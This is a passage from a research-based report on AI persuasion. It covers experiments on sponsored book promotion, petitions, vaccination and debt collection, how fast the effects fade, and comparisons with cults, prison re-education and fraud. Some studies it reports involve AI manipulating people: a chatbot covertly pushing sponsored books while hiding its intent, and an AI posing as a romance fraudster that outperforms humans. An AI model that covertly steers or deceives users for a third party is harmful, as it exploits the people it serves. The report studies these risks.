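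Warning people and labelling the sponsored books only reduced this to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent reduced it to 40.7%, because the chatbot then promoted the books less heavily. When it succeeded, the chatbot had often added caveats about the alternatives or described them in a few flat words. Participants had little protection against this because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere.

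Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1 in cash. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet only 30% to 39% of people in each group kept theirs, with no statistically clear difference between the groups. In a pilot, participants almost always chose $2 over the book. Salvi and colleagues see the lack of a difference between groups as a sign of genuine conviction, because people the chatbot had steered kept their book about as often as everyone else. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points.

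The researchers had predicted that people who used the chatbot would be more likely to keep their book, but they were not. The AI could direct most readers to one novel rather than another, but its praise did not make the novel detectably more valuable to them. Like the volunteers who chose between two identical squares, people choosing among thousands of unfamiliar books have little reason to resist a suggestion, whereas a dollar gave them a reason to consider whether they wanted the book at all.

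### Vaccinations and debts

Two trials of chatbots that promoted the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical cancer, had nearly opposite results. One, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who rated their chance of vaccinating their child at 27 out of 100 on average. Talking to GPT-4o for at least three minutes raised their intentions by 0.33 to 0.48 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot's style. Government leaflets did at least as well, raising intentions by 0.53. Neither the chatbot nor the leaflets detectably increased vaccinations within 45 days, donations to an immunisation charity or clicks on a link for booking an appointment.

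In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave parents at Chinese schools two weeks of access to a chatbot based on GPT-4. By the end, 7.1% of these parents had booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% of parents without the chatbot. Nearly half had asked a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of parents without the chatbot. Yet the chatbot had no clear effect on parents' willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine.

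How willing the parents were at the start may explain much of the contrast. More than 70% of the Chinese parents were already willing, so the chatbot could help them act without changing their minds, as the AI did with people who already supported a petition. Most of the parents in the other trial were reluctant, and even after their intentions rose, they may have been too weak to get them to a clinic. Sehgal and colleagues also cite a trial in which a chatbot made people more willing to take a stool test for bowel cancer but not to have a colonoscopy, which is much more unpleasant.

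Neither vaccine trial is decisive. The first had about 225 parents per group, and only about 9% of the children had been vaccinated by day 45, so the trial could easily have missed an increase of less than about 8 percentage points. The increase in the Chinese trial was only 5.3 points, and most of it consisted of appointments that parents reported themselves. Just 1.3% of daughters in the chatbot group had received the vaccine, compared with 0.1% in the other group. Coordinators also sent parents the chatbot link every four days, and these reminders alone may have prompted some to book.

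Debt collection involves larger sums. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers who asked borrowers to make overdue payments, and found the AI substantially less effective. Handing the calls to humans after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original overdue payment. They were also more likely to miss later payments. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to an AI may feel less binding. Newer systems might do better than those in this March 2025 paper, but better arguments may not help if borrowers feel no embarrassment about breaking a promise to a machine.

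### Does resistance rise with the stakes?

These results run from acts that cost the person almost nothing to acts that cost real money.

| Act | Cost to the person | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one book over another | Almost none | 61.2% chose a promoted book, against 26.8% with neutral descriptions |
| Signing a petition | A few minutes, a name and an email address | 12.8 and 19.7 points more people signed |
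| Donating from a bonus | Up to £1, just received | 21.3 pence more given |
| Keeping a chosen book | $1 in cash forgone | No clear difference |
| Vaccinating a daughter in China | An appointment and $48 to $183 a dose | 5.3 points more booked or vaccinated, 1.2 points more vaccinated |
| Repaying a late debt | The money owed | Less repaid than with human callers |
| Giving up savings or a career | Very high | No comparable experiment |

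The effects in percentage points are mostly smaller for more demanding actions. Fewer people are close to taking such actions in the first place, so the same push will move fewer of them even if resistance doesn't grow with the stakes. The Chinese chatbot raised the odds of booking or vaccinating about fourfold. By comparison, if 30% of a control group signed a petition, an increase of 19.7 points would multiply the odds of signing by only 2.3. People are clearly less likely to take a demanding action, but these trials don't show that the AI's proportional effect is smaller for such actions.

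If a message raises the rate of a rare act from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, a persuader with a million listeners gets 3,000 more of them to act. A persuader who needs one particular person to act still has a 99.6% chance of failing, so high stakes protect a chosen individual far better than they protect a population.

The comparison across studies is rough because the people, models and subjects all differ. A better test would vary only the cost of the action. The first petition experiment did this by randomly giving people different bonuses. Participants with £2 or £4 gave 12 pence more because of the AI, or about 4% of an average bonus of £3, which is close to the 4.9% for all bonuses. Resistance hardly rose over that range, but even £4 is a small sum. Researchers could test larger sums cheaply by asking everyone how much of £100 they would donate and carrying out the choice of one participant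 in a hundred, chosen at random. That would cost about £1 per person, although participants would still be giving away money they had not earned.

### From a small request to a larger one

A persuader who can't get someone to agree to a large request might start with a small one. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser phoned Californian housewives and asked them a few questions about household products. A few days later they asked these women, and others they hadn't called before, to let five or six men search the house for two hours and list everything in it. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of the others. Salespeople call this getting a foot in the door. The usual explanation is that people who have helped once come to see themselves as helpful and want to be consistent.

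Later studies found a much weaker effect. Arthur Beaman and colleagues concluded in a 1983 meta-analysis that it was real but small, and nearly half of the studies they reviewed had found no effect or the opposite one. The average correlation in reviews from that period was between 0.1 and 0.2. If half of all people agreed to the larger request, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that 55% agreed after a small request and 45% without one. Tanya Chartrand and colleagues found in 1999 that starting with a small request could backfire when the same person made the second request immediately, as an AI would if it tried to escalate within one conversation.

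Asking for the larger favour first also works. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week for two years counselling young offenders. Nearly everyone refused, but half then agreed to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, compared with 17% of students who had heard only the smaller request. A preregistered replication in 2021 found the effect again. If people can become more compliant after refusing as well as after agreeing, a small act does not by itself make the next step hard to refuse.

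Milgram's obedience experiments are a more alarming example of gradual escalation. Volunteers increased the supposed shocks in steps of 15 volts, and 26 of the 40 in one well-known version went up to 450 volts. The small steps may have kept volunteers going, since there was never an obvious point at which to stop. But Milgram had no comparison group that started at 450 volts, and an experimenter in the room insisted that the volunteers continue, so we can't tell from the result how much the gradual steps contributed.

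The only direct evidence on AI comes from the petition strategy that led people from shared values to stated intentions and then to a pledge. Its effect of 20.6 points was close to the average for all eight strategies, and the final request was only for a signature. A proper test would randomly assign people to be asked to sign a petition or not, then have an AI ask everyone for a monthly donation some weeks later.

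Without such a test, small requests can seem to make people more willing to accept large ones when they only identify people who were already willing. Nearly everyone who leaves a house to a charity first gave it something small, but most small donors never leave it anything, and the few who do may have cared more from the start. If a persuader makes five increasingly large requests and 60% of those still taking part accept each one, about 8% accept all five, even if accepting one request doesn't make people more likely to accept the next. A persuader who can approach thousands of people at little cost could use the small requests just to find that 8%.

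## How fast views change and how long the change lasts

A fraudster needs his victim to agree for only about a minute, because the money is gone before she has second thoughts. A campaign needs voters to keep agreeing until polling day, and a movement that wants to change a country's morals needs the change to last for decades. AI conversations are already good at producing agreement that lasts a minute. Most of their effect on opinion fades over the following months, and no experiment has run long enough to measure their effect over years.

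### Minutes

Much of an AI's effect may come very early in the conversation. In the 2025 British experiments, a conversation of about nine minutes with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model. The text takes roughly a minute to read, so it had about 70% of the conversation's effect in about a ninth of the time. The comparison is imperfect because a text presents its whole case at once, while a chatbot may spend its first reply asking questions. Still, it suggests that doubling the length of a conversation would produce much less than double the effect.

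Speed also depends on how settled a view is. In late summer 2024, researchers had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, reports double-digit effects in a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Most voters had presumably thought much less about that measure than about Trump.

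### What the follow-ups found

Retention is the share of an immediate persuasive effect that researchers can still measure later. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the first of their 2025 experiments after a month and found that 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained for one set of conversations and 42% for another. In the American election study, roughly a third of the effect remained after a month.

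The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and skilled human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone who had talked to a persuader to take another survey. About 69% of those who had discussed a policy (2,782 people) rated it again five to ten months after the conversation.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards, in points | Effect 5 to 10 months later | Margin of error | Retention |
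|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

The AI was still 1.5 points ahead, but this doesn't show that its effects last longer. Given the margins of error, as much as a quarter of the original effect could have remained for either persuader, and the humans' effect could have disappeared entirely.

The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, meaning they did not publicly commit to a plan before collecting the data. They did reuse the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments, which limited their freedom in choosing an analysis. People who had talked to the AI were also about as likely to return as people who had talked to a human. But the lower end of the margin of error for the AI's effect is only 0.4 points from zero, so researchers should repeat the measurement before anyone relies heavily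 on it.

If the 1.9 points are real, they weaken the objection that participants only pretended to agree, because someone who moved a slider to please a researcher has little reason to move it to the same place ten months later. Hackenburg and colleagues also considered whether the AI's long, rapid messages had left people too little time to think. If so, the AI's effects should have faded faster than the humans', but the researchers saw no sign of this.

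The effect on giving did not last. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave its participants another £1 and asked how much they wanted to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, with a margin of error from −2.2 to 5.0. Save the Children still kept the money from the first round. Fading does much less to undo actions than opinions, since a payment or a vote stands even after the reason for it wears off.

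### Beliefs that stayed changed

Conspiracy theories seem to be an exception. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) retested people from the first of their two experiments after ten days and again after two months. Nieman Lab quotes their conclusion that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months".

The paper has since needed a correction. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, describes inconsistent screening of participants and extra rows that a coding error had added to the public dataset. Costello said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that none of the findings would change. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan added that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. In September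 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. These data still show an average reduction in belief of about 20%, and the reduction was still present two months later.

It isn't clear why a changed belief about the moon landing should last when a changed view on the pension age fades. The conspiracy study dealt with facts, but that can't fully explain the difference, because fact-checks do too. Hyunjin Song, Je Hoon Chae and Tim Groeling report in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) that the effects of fact-checks largely faded within two weeks, although simple reminders made them last longer. Nearly 7,000 people took part, according to a summary of the research, *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026).

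Unlike a standard fact-check, the AI answered each person's own reasons for believing the theory. Participants may also have met few people afterwards who argued for it, whereas people keep hearing arguments on both sides of most policies in the news. If so, changes in political opinion fade partly because people hear opposing arguments, and an AI's influence would last longest on subjects that nobody else is discussing.

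*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* also describes an experiment on theories that had only just appeared. It involved 789 Americans in the days after the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024, and AI conversations lowered belief by 0.38 standard deviations. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the research also suggests that one conversation could make people less susceptible to theories about later events, which would be more useful than a lasting change in their view of a single event.

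Two smaller studies found no fading after two weeks, but neither is strong evidence that the effects lasted in full. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, an AI dialogue made participants more willing to admit that they might be wrong, and the effect was almost the same after 14 days as it was immediately after the dialogue. The margin of error on the difference was about half the size of the effect, so the data are compatible with a loss of nearly half.

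In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were and then discussed them with a chatbot. Among the 47 who came back two weeks later, the average rating on a nine-point scale had fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 after the chatbot argued for leniency, and it was 6.8 when they returned. The further drop from 7.0 to 6.8 was well within what chance would produce, though the paper describes the effect as growing.

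The chatbot in that study also argued for leniency when someone's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, so ratings would have drifted in the chatbot's direction even if its arguments had no effect. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this out as the explanation for their results.

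### The shape of the fading

The simplest model of fading is that the same share of the effect disappears every month. If 39% is left after one month, the midpoint of the British figures, then 39% of that is left after two months, and so on:

retention after t months = 0.39^t

After ten months this gives 0.008%, which would turn an effect of 12.9 points into about a thousandth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues found 1.9 points, so the loss must slow down if both studies describe the same process. One possibility is that 14% of the effect never fades while the rest fades fast:

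retention after t months = 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.29^t

Here the temporary part halves about every 17 days. Alternatively, none of the change may be permanent, but the loss keeps slowing, as it does in many studies of memory. One such curve, 0.39 × t^(−0.445), also matches both figures.

| Time since the conversation | Same share lost every month | Fast fading with a lasting remainder | Loss that keeps slowing |
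|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 2 months | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| 5 months | 0.9% | 14% | 19% |
| 10 months | 0.01% | 14% | 14% |
| 5 years | 0% | 14% | 6% |

Two measurements aren't enough to tell which of the last two columns is right. The columns would differ clearly after five years, when an effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to either 1.8 points or 0.8. If 1.8 points remained, that could mean that everyone kept about a seventh of the change or that about one person in seven kept all of it.

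The larger problem is that the two figures come from different studies. The one-month figure is for GPT-4o, while the later one combines several models, most of them newer, on different policies. Hackenburg and colleagues did not survey the participants in the expert contest after one month. If those people had steadily lost 18% of the remaining effect each month, 14% would also have been left after ten months, without any fast early fading or lasting remainder. In the American election study, a third of the effect was left after a month, which makes fast early fading more likely. A single experiment that surveyed separate groups after a week, a month, three months and a year would settle whether the effect fades quickly at first and then levels off.

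Because the effects of messages fade, the most recent one has an advantage. In experiments that Dennis Chong and James Druckman published in 2010, people who heard opposing political messages some weeks apart usually sided with the more recent one, unless they had thought carefully about the earlier one. If rival campaigns can each hold only one AI conversation with each voter, both should therefore hold it just before the vote.

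### Talking again

People who use a chatbot may talk to it hundreds of times a year, so the effect of a single conversation could badly understate its influence. Suppose that someone has a persuasive conversation every month, that each adds 12.9 points, and that 40% of whatever has built up survives to the next. The level just after each talk then climbs towards:

effect of one talk ÷ (1 − share that survives until the next)

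With monthly talks, the level just after each talk approaches 12.9 ÷ 0.6, or 21.5 points, and fades to 40% of that, or 8.6 points, just before the next. The third talk already brings the level to 20.1 points, so later talks mostly replace what has faded.

More frequent conversations leave less time for the effect to fade, and the model then gives impossible results. Someone whose rating starts at 50 can gain at most 50 points, but the model gives a gain of 68 points for weekly conversations and more than 400 for daily ones. The effects of such frequent conversations therefore can't simply add up. A more reasonable model assumes that each conversation closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to 100. If the first conversation moves someone by 12.9 of the available 50 points, that fraction is 26%.

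| How often they talk | Level just after a talk, if effects simply add | Level if each talk closes 26% of the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 21.5 | 18.3 |
| Weekly | 68 (impossible) | 32.3 |
| Daily | 434 (impossible) | 46.1 |

In the last column, daily conversations would still convert nearly everyone, which is hard to believe. That result depends on the AI having something equally good to say about the pension age every day, and on nobody getting bored or suspicious when the chatbot keeps bringing it up. It also leaves out friends and newspapers that argue the other way.

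Repetition also makes it matter much more whether part of each effect is permanent. If 14% is, every monthly talk adds 1.8 lasting points. After twelve talks these come to almost 22 points, and the temporary part adds another 16, for a total of about 37 if the effects add up. If each effect instead lost the same share every month, the total would level off at 21.5. The permanent part may look trivial after one conversation, but it could be the most important number for a persuader with years to work.

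Few trials of repeated AI conversations exist, and the closest ones, published in 2025 and 2026, don't test whether effects on one issue accumulate over repeated conversations. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), each of 770 Italians talked to one model about one subject, such as climate change, once a week for four weeks. But the study had no control group, and the models had no fixed position to defend. The researchers instructed the models to point out fallacies in the person's arguments and asked participants how far their opinion had changed. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations, so the dataset leaves out most of those who lost interest.

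In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged news items with and without an AI's help over a month. The AI improved their accuracy by 21% on average while it was helping, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start. The study had no comparison group that never used the AI, so boredom or harder items might explain part of the decline. If the AI also contributed, repeated conversations can change what people believe about particular claims and still leave them worse at judging new ones.

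A third trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), had people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. It tracked whether they came to prefer an AI or a human as a partner for various purposes. That preference may indicate how much they would listen to a chatbot later, but not whether their views on any issue changed.

An affordable study could directly test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. One group would talk to a persuasive AI in each of three months, another would do so only in the third month, and a control group would have neutral chats. The monthly model with simple adding predicts an effect of 8.0 points for the first group and 5.2 for the second a month after the last conversation. By the formula used earlier for comparing messages, about 900 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 2 points. If the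 first two groups showed the same effect, the earlier conversations would have added nothing.

Evidence about simpler messages suggests that later repetitions add less to belief than the first. People rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, and Rani and colleagues note that knowing the subject well does not reliably prevent this. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber reported in 2021 that the effect keeps growing with repetition, but that the second encounter adds the most. The effect also fades with time. In a 2021 study by Emma Henderson and colleagues, people rated repeated statements 0.68 points higher than new ones on a seven-point scale when asked straight away, but only 0.14 points higher when asked a month later.

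In 2020 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for up to seven hours a week for a month. The viewers learned things Fox had not covered, and some of their political attitudes shifted. When the payments stopped, most went back to Fox, and about two months later the changes had largely faded. This is some evidence against a large permanent effect, at least for people who return to a source with opposing views.

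### How long human persuasion lasts

The effects of political advertising fade faster than those of the AI conversations did. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomize when and where some of its television advertisements ran. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect was gone within about a week.

Seth Hill and colleagues (2013) combined surveys with records of advertising in the American elections of 2000 and 2006. Most of the advertisements' effect on voters disappeared quickly, although some of it lasted at least six weeks in the presidential race. In the less prominent contests of 2006, advertisements had larger immediate effects that faded faster and more completely. They suggest that people answer partly from what is fresh in their memory and partly from a running impression that survives after they forget the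 reasons for it. Most of the effect of an AI conversation might also fade quickly, while a small part lasts longer.

Deep canvassing provides the best evidence that human persuasion can last. In a 2016 experiment by Broockman and Kalla with 501 voters in Miami, canvassers went door to door and spent about ten minutes asking people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to think about transgender people in light of that experience. These conversations improved attitudes to transgender people by more than Americans' attitudes to gay people had improved between 1998 and 2012, and the change was still there three months later.

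Later experiments found effects that were just as durable but much smaller. In three trials with 6,869 voters, published in 2020, Kalla and Broockman found effects of 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations on prejudice and related policy views, and in one trial the change lasted at least four months. By the conversion used earlier, an effect of 0.08 is about 1.6 points, close to the 1.9 points that remained of the AI's effect after five to ten months. The canvassers and the AI may therefore not differ much in their lasting effect, because most of the AI's large initial effect vanished.

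The methods that change views most right after a conversation may not be the ones whose effects last longest. In one of Kalla and Broockman's experiments, conversations that used only arguments had no effect, while otherwise identical ones that added an exchange of personal stories did. In the 2025 British experiments, by contrast, facts were much more persuasive than the AI version of deep canvassing. The topics and persuaders differed, but a developer who chooses a method by ratings taken right after the conversation could easily discard one with a smaller, longer-lasting effect.

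### Years

Outside experiments, most adults' opinions fluctuate more than they change lastingly. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) compared two accounts of how opinions vary over time, using data from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study that had interviewed the same people three times, two years apart. In the first account, people actively update their views and keep the new ones until something else changes them, while in the second, they have settled dispositions and their answers vary around a fixed point.

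Suppose a woman rates a policy 40 in 2006 and 70 in 2008. If she has updated her view, the best guess for 2010 is close to 70, and her 2006 answer no longer matters. If she has a settled disposition, both answers are rough measurements of the same view, so the best guess is about 55, whichever answer came first. With data from thousands of people, researchers can measure how much weight the older answer deserves.

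Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions better than active updating. Most of the change between interviews was either short-lived or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues. Philipp Lersch (2023) used longer-running surveys from several countries and found more lasting change in adulthood than these three interviews had suggested.

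The follow-ups to AI persuasion experiments look much like what we would expect if people had settled views that a conversation moved mostly temporarily. If a person goes from 50 to 63 during a conversation and is back at 52 ten months later, a survey that interviews her every two years would detect little of the change. The remaining 2 points would count as updating, and the other 11 as another temporary swing. This pattern makes rapid effects in experiments easier to reconcile with the stability of opinion outside them.

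Opinions can still change a great deal over time. In the United States, opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 71% in 1988 to 52% in 2006. Opposition can fall because individuals change their minds or because older opponents die and young supporters reach adulthood. To separate the two, researchers follow each generation from survey to survey. If people born in the 1940s become more favourable, some of them must have changed their minds. Dawn Baunach (2011) estimated that changed minds accounted for about two thirds of the decline and the replacement of older generations by younger ones for the other third.

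That is a net shift of about 0.7 percentage points a year from people changing their minds. Support later grew faster, rising in Gallup's polls from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021, or 1.7 points a year. The AI in the expert contest moved average ratings by 12.9 points in 15 minutes. The units differ, since polls count people and the experiment averages ratings, but the AI changed views much faster. The change in support for same-sex marriage has lasted much longer, and support has not fallen back to its 1988 level.

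No persuader can change the pace of generational replacement. If 1.5% of adults are new each year, and they are 25 points more likely to support something than the people they replace, overall support rises by about 0.4 points a year. An AI could influence what these new adults believe, but even if it persuaded every 18-year-old, the change would take decades to spread through the electorate.

The people who changed their minds seem to have done so under continuing influence. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 28% of supporters of same-sex marriage said they had once held a different view. About a third of them said they changed because they knew someone who was gay, which was the most common reason. A gay brother or colleague is still there the following month, so his influence has less chance to fade than that of a canvasser or an advertisement. A chatbot's influence could last in the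 same way if someone consulted it every day for years and it kept pushing in one direction.

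## The strongest influence on record: cults, captivity, scams and long chatbot use

In most persuasion experiments, the AI has about 15 minutes with each person. A cult may have a weekend and then years, a prison holds people all day, and a romance fraudster may write to his victim every morning for months. People who believe that some influence is nearly irresistible usually have such cases in mind. These cases are easy to misjudge because the news covers converts and victims rather than people who walked away. It helps to ask how many people were exposed to the influence, how many changed, and how many stayed changed.

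### A weekend with the Moonies

In the 1970s many parents feared that the Unification Church, a new religion founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, was brainwashing their adult children. Some paid "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars to kidnap their children and lock them up until they gave up the faith. For her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential Church workshop in the London area in 1979.

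Recruiters at these events never left guests alone and showered them with compliments, according to a review of the book in The Spectator (1984). Yet only 10% of those who attended joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. Barker (2011) concludes in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that the Church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". Most of those who joined and later left did so without being forcibly removed.

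An American study from about the same time, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980), produced similar figures. It tested people at several points in a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and 9% eventually joined. The joiners believed the Church's teachings no more than those who dropped out late and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker personal ties outside it. By that stage, whether someone joined seems to have depended less on how convincing the Church was than on the strength of those outside ties.

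Some opponents of the Church thought it remarkable that, by Barker's numbers, one weekend could lead 4% of guests to give up their careers. They rightly pointed out that a technique doesn't have to work on everybody to be real. For a parent whose son had just gone to a workshop, though, the same figure meant a 96% chance that he would not be a full-time member two years later.

The 4% is also a share of people who had already agreed to spend a weekend with the Church, so the share among everyone its members stopped in the street must have been far lower. The public thought the Church had many more members than it did. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, many indignant listeners complained to the station. High turnover helps explain the difference between public belief and actual membership, since hundreds of people could join over the years without the total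 growing much.

Longer exposure did not make membership permanent either. Barker later found that a large majority of the first generation raised in the Church had left it, even though few persuaders will ever have as much access to anyone as parents and a religious community have to a child.

Much more extreme obedience has occurred in groups that cut their members off from outsiders. In 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at his jungle settlement in Guyana, most of them from poison. About a third were children, and armed guards surrounded the gathering, so persuasion explains only some of the deaths. The adults had already followed Jones to another continent before he asked them to die, and by then most of his doubters had left or stayed behind.

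### Confession and belief in Chinese prisons

The word "brainwashing" entered English in 1950, when the journalist Edward Hunter used it for the Chinese Communists' programme of political re-education. People soon applied it to American soldiers captured in the Korean War, some of whom made propaganda broadcasts for the enemy. According to the Korean War Educator, a website about the war, 7,140 Americans were captured. Of these, 4,418 came home, 21 refused to, and most of the rest died in captivity. The 21 who refused were about 0.5% of the survivors, and most of them eventually left China.

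Far more prisoners collaborated than converted. Julius Segal led a study of 3,323 returning Army prisoners and classed 15% of them as collaborators, meaning that the Army had recommended them for court martial or dishonourable discharge. He classed another 5% as resisters and the remaining 80% as in between. The captors had mostly bribed the collaborators, in the sense used earlier. More than three quarters of the collaborators had met little or no threat or violence, but 92% had responded to offers of reward, such as better food, compared with 10% of the resisters.

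Edgar Schein, an Army psychologist who interviewed returning prisoners, reached a similar conclusion. He found that the captors' indoctrination was not very effective, but their social control was. They broke up friendships and chains of command so that prisoners couldn't rely on each other, and then got them to cooperate, in most cases without changing their beliefs. Albert Biderman, another researcher, said in WNYC's *Symposium on Communist Brainwashing* that every prisoner fell somewhere between complete compliance and complete resistance.

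Western missionaries, doctors, students and businessmen arrested while living in China had a much harsher experience, and many were held for years. Some told reporters on their release that they had been spies and deserved their punishment, although there was no evidence that they had spied. Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) interviewed 15 American civilians from such prisons for *Coercive Persuasion* to find out how this could happen.

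The process relied on other people at least as much as on argument. A prisoner shared a cell with Chinese inmates who criticised him all day and demanded that he criticise himself. Interrogators tried one accusation after another until they found one he couldn't easily refute. If he made up a confession to get peace, they rejected it, and he thought less of himself for having lied. Many prisoners already felt some guilt about having lived comfortably among poor people, and their cellmates taught them to call living that way a crime. One man came to describe his cell as "a sort of home", gradually adopted his cellmates' definition of spying, and decided he had been a spy.

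Nearly all the prisoners complied outwardly, but far fewer changed their beliefs. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, Lifton (1961) studied 25 Western civilians, all of whom had confessed to something. Three or four years after their release, only one was a true convert, and most of the others were more hostile to Communism than before their arrest. Schein and colleagues describe people who came out repeating Communist slogans and then rejected them within a year. Even the few whose views had changed deeply did not become loyal to the Chinese Communists. They were more concerned about selfishness and the poor than before, and some had moved slightly to the left.

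These samples are small, and Schein and colleagues chose people who had been through the programme at its full intensity, so the percentages are rough. The prisoners also returned to families and countries that gave them strong reasons to disown what they had said, and conversions might have lasted longer in China. If so, the beliefs needed constant support from the surroundings. Lifton found that the experience also had lasting effects. Years later, the prisoners were still struggling with fear and guilt, and many also felt that surviving had made them stronger.

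| Case | People who met the influence | Changed at the time | Still changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unification Church workshops, London | Just over 1,000 | 10% joined for more than a week | 4% were full-time members after two years |
| Unification Church workshops, United States | 104 | 9% joined | Not reported |
| American prisoners in Korea | 4,439 survivors | 15% of Army returnees collaborated seriously | 0.5% refused to go home |
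| Western civilians in Chinese prisons | 25 | All confessed | 1 was a convert after three or four years |

Of the cases in the table, the prisons got the most compliance, and they did it by controlling prisoners' food, sleep, social contact and release dates. A chatbot controls none of these. An AI that ran a prison or a workplace could control some of them, but its power over people would then come mainly from that role rather than from its messages.

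### How fraudsters find their victims

Fraudsters can rarely lock anyone up, so most depend on finding people who will respond. Their success rates vary enormously. In 2008 Chris Kanich and colleagues took control of part of a junk email network and tracked nearly 350 million advertisements for a fake online pharmacy. The advertisements led to 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million messages. In 2023 Lei Yu and colleagues published a test of 644 older people in the Chicago area, with an average age of about 85. The researchers contacted them by letter, email and phone in the name of an invented government agency. About 16% engaged with the supposed agency without showing any suspicion.

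Romance fraud falls between these extremes. In a British survey that Monica Whitty and Tom Buchanan published in 2012, 0.65% of adults said they had been victims. That was only about 13 people in the sample, but it implied some 230,000 victims nationwide on a cautious estimate. The survey doesn't show how many people the fraudsters had approached without success. In a common modern version, the fraudster courts the victim for weeks and then mentions a supposedly profitable investment. The victim puts in a little money, sees a fake profit, and may withdraw some of it before investing a much larger sum.

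Americans reported losing $1.14 billion to romance scams in 2023 and $5.7 billion to investment scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The median loss to romance scams was $2,000, but the average across about 64,000 reports was nearly $18,000. A small number of people evidently lost far more than the rest, as we would expect if fraudsters drop unpromising victims early and keep working on those who pay.

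Some fraudsters try to put most people off. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why so many of them say they are from Nigeria when almost everyone has heard of that trick. He argued that sending emails costs almost nothing but dealing with replies takes hours, so fraudsters want replies only from people who will go on to pay, and an absurd story discourages the rest.

Suppose a fraudster writes to a million people and makes £2,000 from each victim who pays. A plausible message brings 10,000 replies, including 80 from people who will eventually pay. An absurd message brings 500 replies, including 50 from people who will pay.

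| Opening message | Income | Profit if each reply costs £20 to handle | Profit if each reply costs 20p to handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | £160,000 | −£40,000 | £158,000 |
| Absurd | £100,000 | £90,000 | £99,900 |

When human labour costs £20 a conversation, only the absurd message is profitable. If a chatbot handles the replies for 20p each, the plausible message becomes the more profitable choice. AI could therefore put more cautious people at risk, even if it is no more persuasive than the human fraudsters it replaces, because conversations with those people would become profitable.

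AI may also be more persuasive than human scammers. In a small week-long study that Gilad Gressel and colleagues released in 2025, people chatted by text with either a human or an AI playing a romance fraudster. The AI won more trust, and 46% of the people who chatted with it complied with a request at the end, compared with 18% of those who chatted with a human. The researchers could not ask people for their savings, as a real fraudster might.

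### Chatbots that agree

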